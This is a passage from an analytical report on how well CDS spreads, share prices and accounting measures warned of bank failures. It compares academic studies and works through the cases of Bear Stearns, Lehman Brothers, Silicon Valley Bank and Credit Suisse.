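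Desai and colleagues found that financial accounts from the end of 2006 helped to predict which US banks in their sample would fail between 2008 and 2010. The failing banks tended to have more bad loans, more lending on commercial property, more large deposits and larger commitments to fund property projects. Loans for construction and commercial property made up 63% of lending at the end of 2004 at the 30 banks that later failed, compared with 44% across the whole sample. By the end of 2007, the shares had risen to 72% and 50%.

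Short interest in March 2007 also predicted failure when the researchers used it alone, but it made no significant difference once they added the accounting figures. Short sellers had identified many of the banks that later failed, but someone with the accounts could have done so too.

Jo and colleagues compared market and accounting signals using 322 US banks from 2010 to 2014, of which 60 failed. They ranked the banks by each measure and counted how many of the failed banks were among the riskiest. The table shows numbers of banks, converted from their percentages. A random fifth of the banks would include 12 failures on average.

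| Measure | Failures in the riskiest fifth, six months ahead | Nine months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability from Merton's model | 49 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Probability of breaching an 8% capital minimum | 43 | 41 |
| Market value of the shares | 45 | 39 |
| Share return compared with the market | 44 | 37 |
| Net income divided by assets | 48 | 47 |

Merton's model did better than a simple profit ratio by one bank at six months and worse by one bank at nine months. Changing the model to predict a breach of capital rules made it worse at ranking banks. At six months, the default probability remained a significant predictor in statistical models that also included the share price, debt and volatility used to calculate it. At nine months, only share volatility was still significant.

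The numbers look impressive because nearly a fifth of the banks failed. Of the roughly 64 banks ranked in the riskiest fifth, 49 failed, so 77% of the warnings were right. That group included 82% of the banks that failed and about 6% of those that survived. If only 5 in 1,000 banks failed, warnings with the same two rates would be right about 7% of the time. Most of the failures also came in 2010 and 2011, when it was widely known that US banks were in trouble. The test shows that the signals could pick out the weakest banks during a crisis, which is easier than predicting a crisis.

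Market signals can still improve a forecast that already uses accounting figures. In the earlier version of the European study, accounting figures alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.20 for downgrades a year ahead. Pseudo-R² measures how well a model fits, and 0 means the model does no better than assuming the same risk for every bank. Adding the distance to default raised it to 0.24, while bond spreads added less. In the published article, Gropp and colleagues say the extra information in market signals may be small but is not insignificant.

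These comparisons leave out much of the practical advantage of prices. They generally pair each set of accounts with a price from about the same time, while a supervisor in the middle of a quarter has a current price and accounts that may be months old. A test of daily alarms would show whether prices give useful warnings between filings, but it would also have to account for the many extra chances for false alarms.

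### What counted as a failure

The studies disagree partly because they predict different events.

| Study | Banks | What counted as failure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gropp and colleagues | European Union, 1991–2001 | Financial-strength grade cut to C or below | 25 with share prices, 19 with bond prices |
| Harada and colleagues | Japan, 1995–2003 | Closure, nationalisation or a similar official step | 8 |
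| Avino and colleagues | US and Europe, 2005–2012 | Nationalisation or new capital from the state | 31 |
| Desai and colleagues | US, 2008–2010 | Failure, excluding rescue mergers | 30 |
| Jo and colleagues | US, 2010–2014 | Closure, bankruptcy, merger at a discount or delisting | 60 |

A downgrade is much milder than a collapse. Of the 32 European banks that Fitch/IBCA downgraded, 11 received support and 8 went through a major restructuring. The other 13 had experienced neither by the end of the study, although 6 of their downgrades came in its final months. The study counts HSBC Bank as a failure because of a downgrade in May 1991. Predicting a downgrade may also mean predicting when a rating agency will react to public information. To address this, the researchers included each bank's existing rating and found that the signals still helped.

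In Jo and colleagues' sample, 23 of the 60 failures were banks that left the stock exchange, 9 of them voluntarily. A voluntary departure need not involve any loss to creditors, so a CDS contract might never have paid out. Share prices may predict delistings better than they predict insolvency, since an exchange may remove a company whose share price is very low.

Government capital is even harder to classify. Avino and colleagues treat it as a sign of failure. Ben-David and colleagues count only banks on the FDIC's list as failures, and suggest that the US banks given capital under the government's 2008 rescue programme may have been the ones officials wanted to save. The two studies could therefore classify the same bank differently. Avino and colleagues found that larger banks were more likely to fail in the years up to 2008, and suggested that governments were quicker to bail them out.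 A model trained on data that count bailouts as failures partly predicts what governments will do.

Suppose an alarm flags ten banks, of which four collapse, four need a rescue and two remain healthy. The alarm was right 40% of the time if rescued banks count as survivors, and 80% if they count as failures. A study of hidden insolvency should count an insolvent bank that a government rescues as a failure, but not a solvent bank that accepts cheap capital. A study of CDS payouts should count either bank only if a credit event occurs.

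Desai and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they also counted rescue mergers, such as those of Wachovia and National City, as failures.

### Thresholds chosen afterwards and samples with few failures

Researchers who already know which banks failed can choose a threshold that separates them from the rest. In an earlier version of their paper, Gropp and colleagues tried two rules that combined the distance to default with bond spreads. Flagging banks that were worse than the median on both signals separated failures from survivors to a statistically significant degree, whereas flagging banks that were worse than the median on one and in the worst quarter on the other did not. The first rule may be better, but only a test on banks outside the sample could rule out luck.

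The accounting alarm has a related problem. Ben-David and colleagues identified the lowest tenth of banks using data from each full ten-year period, which put the equity cut-off for 2005–2014 at 7.66% of assets. A supervisor in 2006 could not have known that cut-off, because it depended on banks' capital during and after the crisis.

The method used to calculate distance to default can matter as much as the threshold. Harada and colleagues normally solved Merton's model with the iterative loop, which put Hokkaido Takushoku's distance below zero for about a year before the bank failed. They also tried the European study's method, which solves both equations at once and assumes that assets grow at the safe interest rate. This kept the distance fairly stable, and they concluded that the method would not have predicted the failure.

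Whether a signal appears to predict bank failure can depend on when it is measured. Knaup and Wagner found that banks whose shares reacted strongly to a CDS index were more likely to fail, but Desai and colleagues later found no such link. Desai and colleagues measured the reaction between October 2006 and March 2007, when the index hardly moved. Knaup and Wagner measured it as little as one or two quarters before each failure, when the crisis was already obvious, so although their signal predicted failure, it would have given little warning.

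Even a test that avoids these problems needs enough failures. The hit rate in Japan was four out of eight, or 50%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. The true range is wider because banks that fail in the same crisis share many causes. Avino and colleagues' 31 failures likewise provide less evidence than 31 independent failures would, since 20 of them happened in one year.

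This shortage is worst for large banks with actively traded CDS. Accounting signals have a far longer record because small banks fail more often and every bank files accounts. In the US, 1,351 banks failed from 1988 to 1990 and 362 from 2009 to 2011, but most had no CDS and many had no listed shares.

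## Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, 2007–2008

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were among the few large firms that failed while their CDS were actively traded. Both investment banks borrowed heavily through repos, short-term loans secured on bonds, which they had to keep renewing. They lost money on mortgages and property, and lenders withdrew their funding. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in March 2008 with help from the Federal Reserve. Lehman went bankrupt six months later, and only its CDS paid out.

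### Large banks' spreads before the crisis

At the start of 2007, CDS prices implied almost no danger at large banks. *How the Subprime Crisis Went Global* (Eichengreen, Mody and colleagues, 2012) uses five-year spreads for 45 large US and European financial institutions. The median fell to 7.5 basis points in the week of 17 January 2007. It was still only 12 basis points in the second week of July, just before spreads rose sharply on news of large losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit).

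Bear Stearns had the highest spread of the 45 that week, at 55 basis points, almost five times the median. The paper says that some investors "evidently, knew about the extent of its leverage". Public news could also explain the high spread, since two hedge funds that Bear managed had collapsed in June. Even so, assuming the usual 40% recovery rate, 55 basis points implies a default probability of less than 1% a year.

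Eichengreen and colleagues then measured how far the banks' spreads moved together. They used principal components analysis, which constructs the series that explains as much as possible of the weekly changes at all 45 banks, then a second series that explains as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Such common factors explained 62% of the movement in spreads before July 2007 and 77% between then and Lehman's failure.

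An earlier version, *How the Subprime Crisis Went Global* (Eichengreen, Mody and colleagues, 2009), follows the first series over time. The series explained just over 40% of the movement before the crisis, 56% in early March 2008 and almost 60% in May. Its share briefly reached 65% after Lehman failed. The researchers suggest that investors knew banks held risky assets but not which banks held what, so they treated all banks as riskier.

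An alarm that excluded these common movements would therefore have used only about a quarter of the weekly changes in spreads. But the percentages measure changes, and banks whose spreads rise together can still have spreads at very different levels, as Bear and other banks did in July 2007.

### Bear Stearns

The table combines share prices from the Reuters timeline *Crisis in Credit* with CDS spreads reported by Eichengreen and colleagues, CFO magazine, and Hett and Schmidt.

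| Date | Event | Share price | Five-year CDS spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2007 | A month after the hedge funds collapsed | | 55 bp |
| 8 January 2008 | Alan Schwartz becomes chief executive | $71.01 | |
| Last weeks before the collapse | Investors watch the CDS market for signs of trouble | | 740 bp |
| 12 March | Schwartz says on television that Bear has ample cash | $61.58 | |
| 14 March | Bear receives an emergency loan | $30.85 | |
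| 16 March | JPMorgan agrees to buy Bear | $2 offered | Falls by more than 350 bp over the weekend |

Bear's shares moved first, losing more than half their value in the year after January 2007, when they had traded above $170. In the last weeks, CDS spreads were the clearer warning. According to CFO, the spread more than doubled to 740 basis points, while the shares fell only 13% between 8 January and 12 March. The share price then halved in two days.

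Stock analysts reacted much more slowly than either market. On 12 March their average target for Bear's share price was $98.87, or 61% above the market price. Two days later, after the emergency loan, the average target was $93.62, about three times the market price. Standard & Poor's rated Bear at A until 14 March, when it cut the rating to BBB, which is still investment grade.

A spread of 740 basis points was extreme for a large bank, but it implied only a 12% chance of default within a year and 46% within five years, assuming 40% recovery. Quotes for one-year protection might have implied a higher chance of early default, and some sellers may have expected a rescue.

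Bear's regulator had little warning from its own capital measures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the large investment banks under a voluntary programme that required capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that Bear collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. In April 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, still described Bear as well capitalised.

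SEC staff knew of other warning signs: Bear's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, its leverage was high, and its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The inspector general found that the staff had made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or the leverage.

The liquidity rules prepared firms for a year without unsecured loans. In March 2008, lenders also refused to make short-term loans secured by bonds worth more than the loans. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division responsible, later testified that supervisors had not anticipated a run on a well-capitalised securities firm with high-quality assets (ThinkAdvisor, 2009).

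That explanation assumes Bear was solvent. The inspector general did not recalculate Bear's capital or try to establish why it collapsed, so the audit can't show whether Bear was solvent when the run began, and its CDS spread could have risen in either case.

### Why Bear's swaps never paid

On Friday 14 March, the Federal Reserve lent to Bear through JPMorgan so that Bear could meet its obligations that day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. Bear concluded that it would still have to file for bankruptcy on Monday unless another firm bought it. On Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, and it later raised the price to $10. Bear repaid the emergency loan on Monday with JPMorgan's backing, as the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* describes.

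Bear had not missed a payment or filed for bankruptcy, so no credit event had occurred. Its creditors now expected JPMorgan to repay them, and Bear's CDS spread fell.

Buyers of protection who were right about Bear's weakness could still lose heavily. Suppose a buyer insured $10 million of its debt at 740 basis points on Friday, and the spread fell to 390 by Monday. The buyer would then be paying 3.5 percentage points a year more than the market rate. Assuming 40% recovery and zero interest rates, the premiums would last about 4.3 years on average, so cancelling the contract would cost about $1.5 million. Someone who had bet against the shares would have made a large profit over the same weekend.

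Bear Stearns's CDS spread of 740 basis points was a false alarm if failure means an event that triggers CDS payouts, but a correct warning if it means that shareholders were ruined or that the bank could not survive without outside help.

### Lehman after the Bear rescue

On 17 March, the Federal Reserve began offering overnight loans to investment banks through a new programme, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility. CDS spreads on Wall Street firms fell. By early May, Lehman's spread was about 188 basis points, half its level on 20 August.

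This fall could mean that Lehman was safer, because the new loans made it less likely to run out of cash. It could also mean that investors expected the government to rescue Lehman as it had rescued Bear.

Evidence from bonds supports some role for rescue expectations. *Bond Market Response to the Collapse of Prominent Investment Banks* (Li, Madura and Richie, 2013) found that bond prices stayed level or rose slightly after the Bear rescue and fell sharply after Lehman's bankruptcy. The losses after Lehman were larger on bonds from financial institutions that investors had presumed safe because of their size and credit rating.

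| Date in 2008 | Event | Market signal |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lehman reports record annual profit | Shares reach $65.73 |
| Early May | Seven weeks after the Bear rescue | CDS at about 188 bp |
| 9 June | Lehman raises $6 billion of new capital | Shares trade below book value |
| 20 August | Lehman is looking for an investor | CDS at 376 bp |
| 31 August | Balance sheet shows equity of $28 billion | |
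| 9 September | News that talks with a Korean bank have ended | CDS rises by almost 200 bp |
| 12 September | Lehman has almost no cash left | Shares close under $4 |
| 15 September | Lehman files for bankruptcy | CDS later pays 91.375 per 100 |

The share prices come from the bankruptcy examiner's report, as quoted by the Jamaica Gleaner (2010). In January 2008, investors valued Lehman at more than $30 billion, and it had just announced earnings of over $4 billion for the year to November 2007.

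Regulators were watching Lehman closely by the summer of 2008. Sirri told the Senate on 19 June that the SEC had revised its analysis of investment banks' capital and liquidity since Bear's sale (*Testimony Concerning Oversight of Risk Management at Investment Banks*, 2008). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the Federal Reserve and the SEC were asking whether Lehman would have enough capital after writing down its assets and whether it had enough cash to survive a run like Bear's.

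Lehman's official capital ratio was 11.6% shortly before its bankruptcy, and it still had an A rating when it filed, so neither measure suggested that failure was close. Its CDS prices gave a stronger warning than its rating did. CFO magazine had reported that summer that CDS prices anticipated more than half of rating changes, by as much as three months.

The final run on Lehman took less than a week. On 9 September, investors learned that Korea Development Bank would not invest in the firm. Hedge funds withdrew their business, short-term lenders reduced their loans, and JPMorgan, which processed many of Lehman's repos, demanded more collateral. A sale to the British bank Barclays fell through on 14 September, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 the next morning.

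### When Lehman became insolvent

The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the collapse. One of his tasks was to find out when Lehman became insolvent, because creditors could sometimes recover payments it made after that date. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) uses market prices to estimate whether Lehman was solvent on each trading day from June to September.

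His advisers added the market value of Lehman's shares to the market value of its debts, which gave a market value for its assets. They compared this with the face value of the debts. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple test:

- equity cushion = market value of the shares − discount on the debt

Suppose all the shares are worth $12 billion and long-term debt with a face value of $115 billion trades at 90 cents on the dollar. The discount on the debt is $11.5 billion, and subtracting it from the value of the shares leaves a cushion of $0.5 billion. If the debt falls to 88 cents while the shares are still worth $12 billion, the discount grows to $13.8 billion and the cushion becomes minus $1.8 billion.

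This test adds the value of a firm's shares to the value of its debts, which cancels out the option value in an insolvent firm's shares. Bondholders lose an amount equal to that option value because they bear the risk that the assets will not recover. Unlike Merton's model, the test doesn't require an estimate of asset volatility.

By this measure Lehman was insolvent from 11 to 15 July, on 28 July, on several days between 19 and 28 August, on 4 September, and on every trading day from 8 September. From 10 July, the cushion was below 1% of assets on every day but one.

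That figure gives a rough distance to default. With a cushion of 1%, an asset volatility of 2% a year and no expected growth, the distance is 0.5, and the chance that assets will be worth less than debts in a year is about 30%. Higher volatility would reduce the distance. The CDS spread on 20 August implied only a 6% chance of default within a year. The two estimates cover different events, insolvency and a credit event respectively.

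For the calculation, the advisers assumed that five bonds represented all of Lehman's long-term debt, and they valued most of its other liabilities in full. They also corrected for an accounting rule that let Lehman report some of its own debt at market value. By the end of May, that reporting had made Lehman's debts look $5.4 billion smaller than the amount it owed.

A larger problem is that bond prices reflect the losses creditors expect from a disorderly bankruptcy. Fear of a run would therefore lower the estimated value of Lehman's assets, even if they would have covered its debts had it stayed open. Investors' demand for higher returns in a crisis would also lower the estimate.

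Prices could also have been too high, because investors did not know everything about Lehman. Korea Development Bank had said on 2 September that it was ending the talks, a week before the news became public. Valukas therefore judged that there was enough evidence to support a finding of insolvency from 2 September, whereas market prices alone supported one only from 8 September.

Investors also did not know about Repo 105, an accounting device that temporarily removed assets from Lehman's balance sheet, or how little of its emergency reserve was readily available. Lehman had counted collateral it had placed with its clearing banks as part of this reserve. An internal table for 10 September showed that $27 billion of the $37 billion reserve had a "low" ability to be turned into cash, which could take one to two weeks. Valukas did not estimate how far prices would have fallen if investors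 had known.

In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) estimated Lehman's equity from its balance sheet. Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion, leaving equity of about $28 billion. About $60 billion of the assets were doubtful, mostly property and private equity investments, and other financial institutions thought these were worth $15 billion to $30 billion less than Lehman claimed. Subtracting that difference leaves equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. In *Lehman's Balance Sheet and Solvency*, Ball (2018) raised the upper estimate of the overvaluation to $32 billion, which lowers the bottom of the equity range to minus $4 billion.

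Ball concluded that Lehman was near the border of solvency at market prices, and was probably solvent if its assets were valued at what they would eventually pay. He disputed the Federal Reserve's explanation for letting Lehman fail. Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke said that Lehman had too little collateral for a legal loan, and Fed officials repeatedly called the firm insolvent. Ball found that they had never published an analysis of Lehman's balance sheet to support this.

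Ball also calculated that a loan could have covered even an extreme run. If every creditor except the holders of its $115 billion of long-term debt had demanded repayment, Lehman would have needed $455 billion. Its assets were worth about $570 billion after write-downs. This argument depends on the assets keeping roughly that value while Lehman remained open.

The FCIC heard conflicting judgments about Lehman's solvency. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, denied that the firm had a hole in its capital, while Bernanke thought it was very likely insolvent. Ken Lewis, who headed Bank of America when it considered buying Lehman, thought Lehman had overvalued its assets.

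Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* calls Ball's estimate very hopeful. Lehman had shown its books to potential investors around the world for months, but none except Barclays was willing to buy it. The article considers this consistent with William Cline and Joseph Gagnon's 2013 judgment that Lehman was deeply insolvent. The lack of buyers is evidence against Ball's more optimistic figures, but buyers may have stayed away because they feared a run or hoped for government help with the losses.

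Whether Lehman was insolvent or only nearly so matters for judging the market signal, although Money and Banking argued in a later article that the distinction hardly matters for a central bank. If Ball is right, investors were pricing a firm on the edge of insolvency that a run could destroy, but if Cline and Gagnon are right, even the prices of early September greatly understated how much Lehman had lost.

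The low auction price of Lehman's bonds does not settle the dispute over its solvency, because the bankruptcy itself caused large losses, including tens of billions of dollars when trading partners ended their derivative contracts. Unsecured creditors bore much of the damage. If secured lenders had been repaid in full and the $115 billion of long-term debt had absorbed all the losses, a shortfall of $100 billion, or 18% of Lehman's assets, would have wiped out 87% of that debt. A firm could therefore be close to solvent before bankruptcy and its unsecured creditors could still recover very little afterwards.

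### Lead times under three thresholds

The published quotes are too scattered to show exactly when spreads crossed every threshold, but they put limits on the lead times. Lead times in the table run to Bear's emergency loan on 14 March 2008 and Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The middle threshold is half of Bear's final reported spread.

| Five-year CDS threshold | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
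|---|---|---|
| 50 bp | At least 8 months | Roughly 4 to 14 months |
| 370 bp | A few weeks | At least 26 days |
| 700 bp | A few weeks at most | A few days at most |

In July 2007, a spread threshold of 50 basis points would have flagged Bear Stearns and few, if any, of the other 44 institutions. A year later, the same threshold would have been almost useless. In the week of 1 October 2008, the median spread reached 417 basis points among US banks and 130 among European banks. Even a threshold of 370 would have flagged more than half of the US banks that week.

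Lehman stood out more clearly when investors compared its share price with its accounts. Its shares traded well below book value from the start of June, and mostly at 40% to 60% of it from July. Its main competitors traded above book value for most of the summer. An alarm set to go off when a bank's shares fell below book value would have given at least 15 weeks' warning. Valukas's equity cushion first turned negative on 11 July, about nine weeks before the bankruptcy, but it was positive again within days.

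### Survivors and a panic that seemed to pass

Lehman's failure raised spreads at the remaining investment banks. *Contagion Effects in the Aftermath of Lehman's Collapse* (Dumontaux and Pop, 2013) found abnormal jumps in surviving financial firms' CDS spreads. Officials had justified letting Lehman fail partly by saying markets had had time to prepare. The size of the reaction suggests that investors were not fully prepared for the bankruptcy or its consequences.

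Share prices fell most at the largest financial firms, at firms in Lehman's line of business and at mortgage firms, and the size of the fall varied with each firm's risk, leverage and profitability. So although spreads moved together to an unusual degree, investors were still distinguishing between firms.

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs both had extreme CDS spreads in the weeks after Lehman failed, and both survived with public support. On 21 September, the Federal Reserve approved their applications to become bank holding companies, which put them under its supervision. It also let their London subsidiaries borrow from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which it had refused to do for Lehman's a week earlier. In October, the US Treasury bought $10 billion of preferred shares in each firm.

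Their CDS never paid out, so a study that counts credit events would record two false alarms. Avino and colleagues' definition of failure includes government purchases of new shares, and under it both warnings could count as correct. Because neither classification shows what would have happened without support, the firms' survival is weak evidence that the spreads were too high.

Iceland's banks seemed to be a clearer false alarm. Fitch Solutions reported that in July 2008, CDS spreads on Kaupthing and Glitnir rose 35% above Bear's levels just before its sale, which would put them at about 1,000 basis points. The panic subsided after the banks published their second-quarter earnings. In August, CFO magazine cited the episode as a reason to doubt CDS prices, which insiders said contained "noise" from speculation.

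Both banks collapsed in early October, along with Landsbanki, the third of Iceland's large banks, and CDS on all three paid out. A test with a one-month horizon would have counted the July signal as a false alarm. With a three-month horizon, the result would have depended on the day in July when the spread crossed the threshold.

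## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, 2022–2023

US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, and nine days later the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed bond losses nearly as large as its equity. It had no actively traded CDS, so its share price was the main market signal. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the takeover, but its CDS spreads had signalled distress more than five months earlier.

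### Silicon Valley Bank's shares and its bond losses

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of the year, its parent company, SVB Financial, had equity of about $16 billion and unrealized losses of about $15 billion on held-to-maturity bonds. Its third-quarter accounts, published in November, had shown similar figures, so investors could have compared the losses with equity four months before the bank failed.

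Jiang and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of US banks had larger unrecognized losses than Silicon Valley Bank, and that about a tenth had less capital. Its reliance on uninsured deposits was far more unusual, exceeded by only about 1% of banks. A warning signal based on bond losses alone would have ranked several hundred banks as riskier.

SVB Financial's share price was a mixed signal. The shares fell about two-thirds in 2022, while US bank shares overall fell about a quarter. Some of that gap was probably unrelated to solvency, because the bank's customers were start-ups whose funding was shrinking. The shares then rose about 16% from the start of 2023 to 8 March, when they closed near $268.

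At that price, investors valued the company at about $16 billion, roughly its book equity, which did not include the losses on held-to-maturity securities. Either they overlooked those losses or they thought the deposit franchise was worth about as much, which was defensible only as long as depositors stayed.

Two days before the bank failed, Merton's model would also have shown a fairly low risk of default. For debts of $195 billion, an assumed share volatility of 60% and no expected growth, the quick method gives a distance to default of 1.7 and a 4% chance of default within a year.

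Some short sellers had understood the problem. In January 2023 the investor William Martin pointed out publicly that Silicon Valley Bank's losses on held-to-maturity bonds exceeded its tangible equity. But short interest was only around 5% of the shares in early March, not much above the 4.1% that Desai and colleagues found for March 2007 at banks that later failed.

According to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day its shares fell by 60% and depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. An alarm triggered by the fall in the shares would have come about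 a day before the closure, when the run had already started.

### Credit Suisse's alarm of October 2022

Credit Suisse had been losing investors' confidence for years, after a series of scandals and failed reorganisations. In June 2022 it had to pay 9.75% a year, far more than comparable banks, on new Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which absorb losses before ordinary creditors do. FINMA later wrote that the bank already looked like an outlier among its competitors on market indicators.

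On Saturday 1 October, a tweet about trouble at an unnamed international investment bank set off speculation about Credit Suisse. On Monday, according to Bloomberg, Credit Suisse's one-year CDS spread rose above 500 basis points and its five-year spread rose to just over 300, inverting the term structure. Bloomberg put the chance of default within five years at about 23%, which matches the usual formula assuming 40% recovery. The one-year spread implied an 8% chance of default within a year.

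Traders gave several reasons not to take the move seriously:

- Few contracts changed hands that day, so small orders had a large effect.
- Most traders blamed a general flight from risk. Britain's government bond market had nearly seized up the week before.
- Boaz Weinstein of the hedge fund Saba Capital thought investors were using the bank's CDS as a proxy for other risks.
- Filippo Alloatti, a portfolio manager at Federated Hermes, called the reaction overblown. He pointed to the bank's capital and liquidity, and expected the state to step in if necessary.

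The share price seemed to support them, since it recovered by the close after falling 12% to a record low during the day. But it was already so low that *What is happening at Credit Suisse* (Hetzner, 2022) put the bank's market value at about a quarter of its tangible book equity of 42.5 billion francs. The bank's ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets, the capital ratio that regulators watch most closely, was a comfortable 13.5%.

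Credit Suisse was in more danger than the sceptics thought. In the last quarter of 2022, customers withdrew 138 billion of its roughly 370 billion Swiss francs in deposits, much of it in October. The bank had built up enough extra liquidity during the Covid-19 pandemic to cover the withdrawals.

Officials were also far more worried about Credit Suisse than its capital ratio suggested. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, set up a crisis unit in early October 2022, spoke to the bank every day, and asked for emergency plans that included selling the entire group. The authorities decided not to disclose this. CDS traders could not see the plans or the daily cash figures, but their view of the bank was closer to the regulator's private assessment than to the picture given by the published ratios. They may have had good information or been reacting to the same rumours as the depositors.

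The five-year spread reached a new record of about 450 basis points around the beginning of December, after Credit Suisse disclosed large outflows and rating agencies downgraded it again. The bank sold nearly 4 billion francs of long-term bonds in early January and rebuilt some of its liquidity, and by early March the spread had fallen below 400 basis points. The term structure still had its normal upward slope on Friday 10 March, so an alarm based on inversion would not have been active nine days before the takeover.

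The October alarm therefore came 24 weeks before the takeover but did not last. It would count as false in a test with a three-month horizon but correct in one with a six-month horizon, if a forced sale counts as failure. The two higher thresholds used earlier for Bear Stearns and Lehman give lead times of at least 15 weeks at 370 basis points and about four days at 700.

### Five days in March 2023

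The failure of Silicon Valley Bank made investors look for other weak banks. Credit Suisse did not share Silicon Valley Bank's problem with bonds, and its chief executive said it had hedged its interest-rate risk. But on 14 March, in an annual report delayed by questions from the US securities regulator, it admitted "material weaknesses" in its financial reporting controls.

The next day the chairman of Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, ruled out putting in more money. Credit Suisse's shares fell by as much as 30% and had lost more than 75% over twelve months, according to S&P Global (2023).

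| Date | Deposits withdrawn (francs) | CDS market |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 1.6 billion | Five-year spread above its December record |
| 14 March | 2.7 billion | One-year spread at 836 bp, term structure deeply inverted |
| 15 March | 13.2 billion | Traders see one-year quotes of up to 1,200 bp |
| 16 March | 17.1 billion | One-year cost more than double that of Bear or Lehman on their last full trading day |
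| 17 March | 10.1 billion | Five-year spread still far above its level a week earlier |

One-year protection on Credit Suisse's debt became very expensive on 14 March 2023, about a day before the worst of the run, when FINMA's figures show that withdrawals were still modest. That would have helped a trading partner decide whether to renew an overnight loan, but it would have been of little use to a supervisor, who already had the daily withdrawal figures.

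On the evening of 15 March, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary. Credit Suisse borrowed 48 billion francs the next day and another 20 billion on the 17th. FINMA concluded that the bank would have become insolvent by midday without the second loan. On Sunday morning, Credit Suisse estimated that it needed about 100 billion francs in cash to open normally on Monday. By evening, UBS had agreed to buy it for about $3.2 billion, with the state guaranteeing up to 9 billion francs of losses on hard-to-value assets.

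### One-year quotes from 836 to 3,500 basis points

Accounts of that week give very different figures for the cost of insuring Credit Suisse's debt. The default probabilities below assume 40% recovery.

| Source of the quote | Maturity | Spread | Implied chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAQ, a pricing service, 14 March | 1 year | 836 bp | 13% within 1 year |
| Traders, morning of 15 March | 1 year | up to 1,200 bp | 18% within 1 year |
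| Highest figures at the peak of the panic | 1 year | about 3,500 bp | 44% within 1 year |
| S&P Global, 15 March | 5 years | 555 bp | 37% within 5 years |
| FINMA, 15 March | 5 years | above 1,000 bp | at least 56% within 5 years |

The figures differ partly because they date from different times. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Default Swaps Are 18 Times UBS, 9 Times Deutsche Bank* gives both of the lower one-year figures. The 836 was the last quote the pricing service recorded on Tuesday, while the 1,200 came from two people who had seen dealers' prices on Wednesday morning. Recorded prices can lag behind dealers' prices on a frantic day. The two five-year figures for 15 March, one nearly twice the other, probably differ for the same reason.

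The way dealers quoted can explain most of the remaining difference between reported spreads. *The Credit Suisse turmoil triggered a throwback to 2008* (Ramnarayan and Ronalds-Hannon, 2023) reported that on 15 March dealers were asking for payment upfront, and that the gap between their buying and selling prices was as wide as 10 points. Suppose a dealer would buy one-year protection for 21 points and sell it for 31, with a fixed premium of 100 basis points. The buying price converts to a yearly spread of about 2,700 basis points, the midpoint of 26 to about 3,500, and the selling price to about 4,500. Two people could therefore correctly report spreads 1,800 basis points apart from the same quote.

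Converting the upfront price to an annual spread produces a larger number, because at 3,500 basis points a buyer of one-year protection can expect to pay premiums for only about nine months. The upfront price is easier to interpret. A price of 26 points for a contract that pays 60 on default implies a risk-neutral default probability of a little under one half.

Some of the buyers had little choice about the price. Banks that trade derivatives lose money if a trading partner defaults, and they have to report a loss when that default becomes more likely. Their risk desks buy CDS to offset these losses. Ramnarayan and Ronalds-Hannon describe such desks rushing to buy CDS in a thin market on 15 March. CDS on Credit Suisse covered a net $2.06 billion of debt on 10 March, while the bank's balance sheet was nearly $575 billion.

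Thin trading can't fully explain the surge, however. Some of the bank's ordinary bonds, which trade in a separate and larger market, fell by as much as 40 cents on the dollar the same day. Spreads for similarly rated banks were also much lower. S&P Global put their five-year average at 113 basis points, about a fifth of its figure for Credit Suisse.

### Insolvency or lost confidence

Credit Suisse's main capital ratio fell from 14.4% at the end of 2021 to 13.5% in the middle of 2022. It rose to 14.1% by the end of that year, shortly before the bank failed, because shareholders had put in another 4 billion francs. Its liquidity ratio was 144% of the minimum. Anyone relying on these figures would have thought the bank was recovering.

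FINMA's president, Marlene Amstad, said on the night of the takeover that Credit Suisse had met its requirements until the final week. She added that Switzerland's rules for very large banks were "strongly geared at solvency problems" (Hetzner's *Credit Suisse received a clean bill of health from regulators* (2023)). The Swiss National Bank's stability report that June blamed the crisis on repeated incidents at Credit Suisse, whereas its stress tests had assumed that a crisis would begin with a shock to the economy (The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023)).

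This would put Credit Suisse in the middle zone of the run model from the start of this report, where a bank survives unless depositors leave. FINMA's wording fits that reading, since it considered the bank solvent on 17 March if valued as a continuing business. If the bank had stopped paying, accountants would have had to value its assets at what they would fetch in a sale, which would have greatly reduced its equity.

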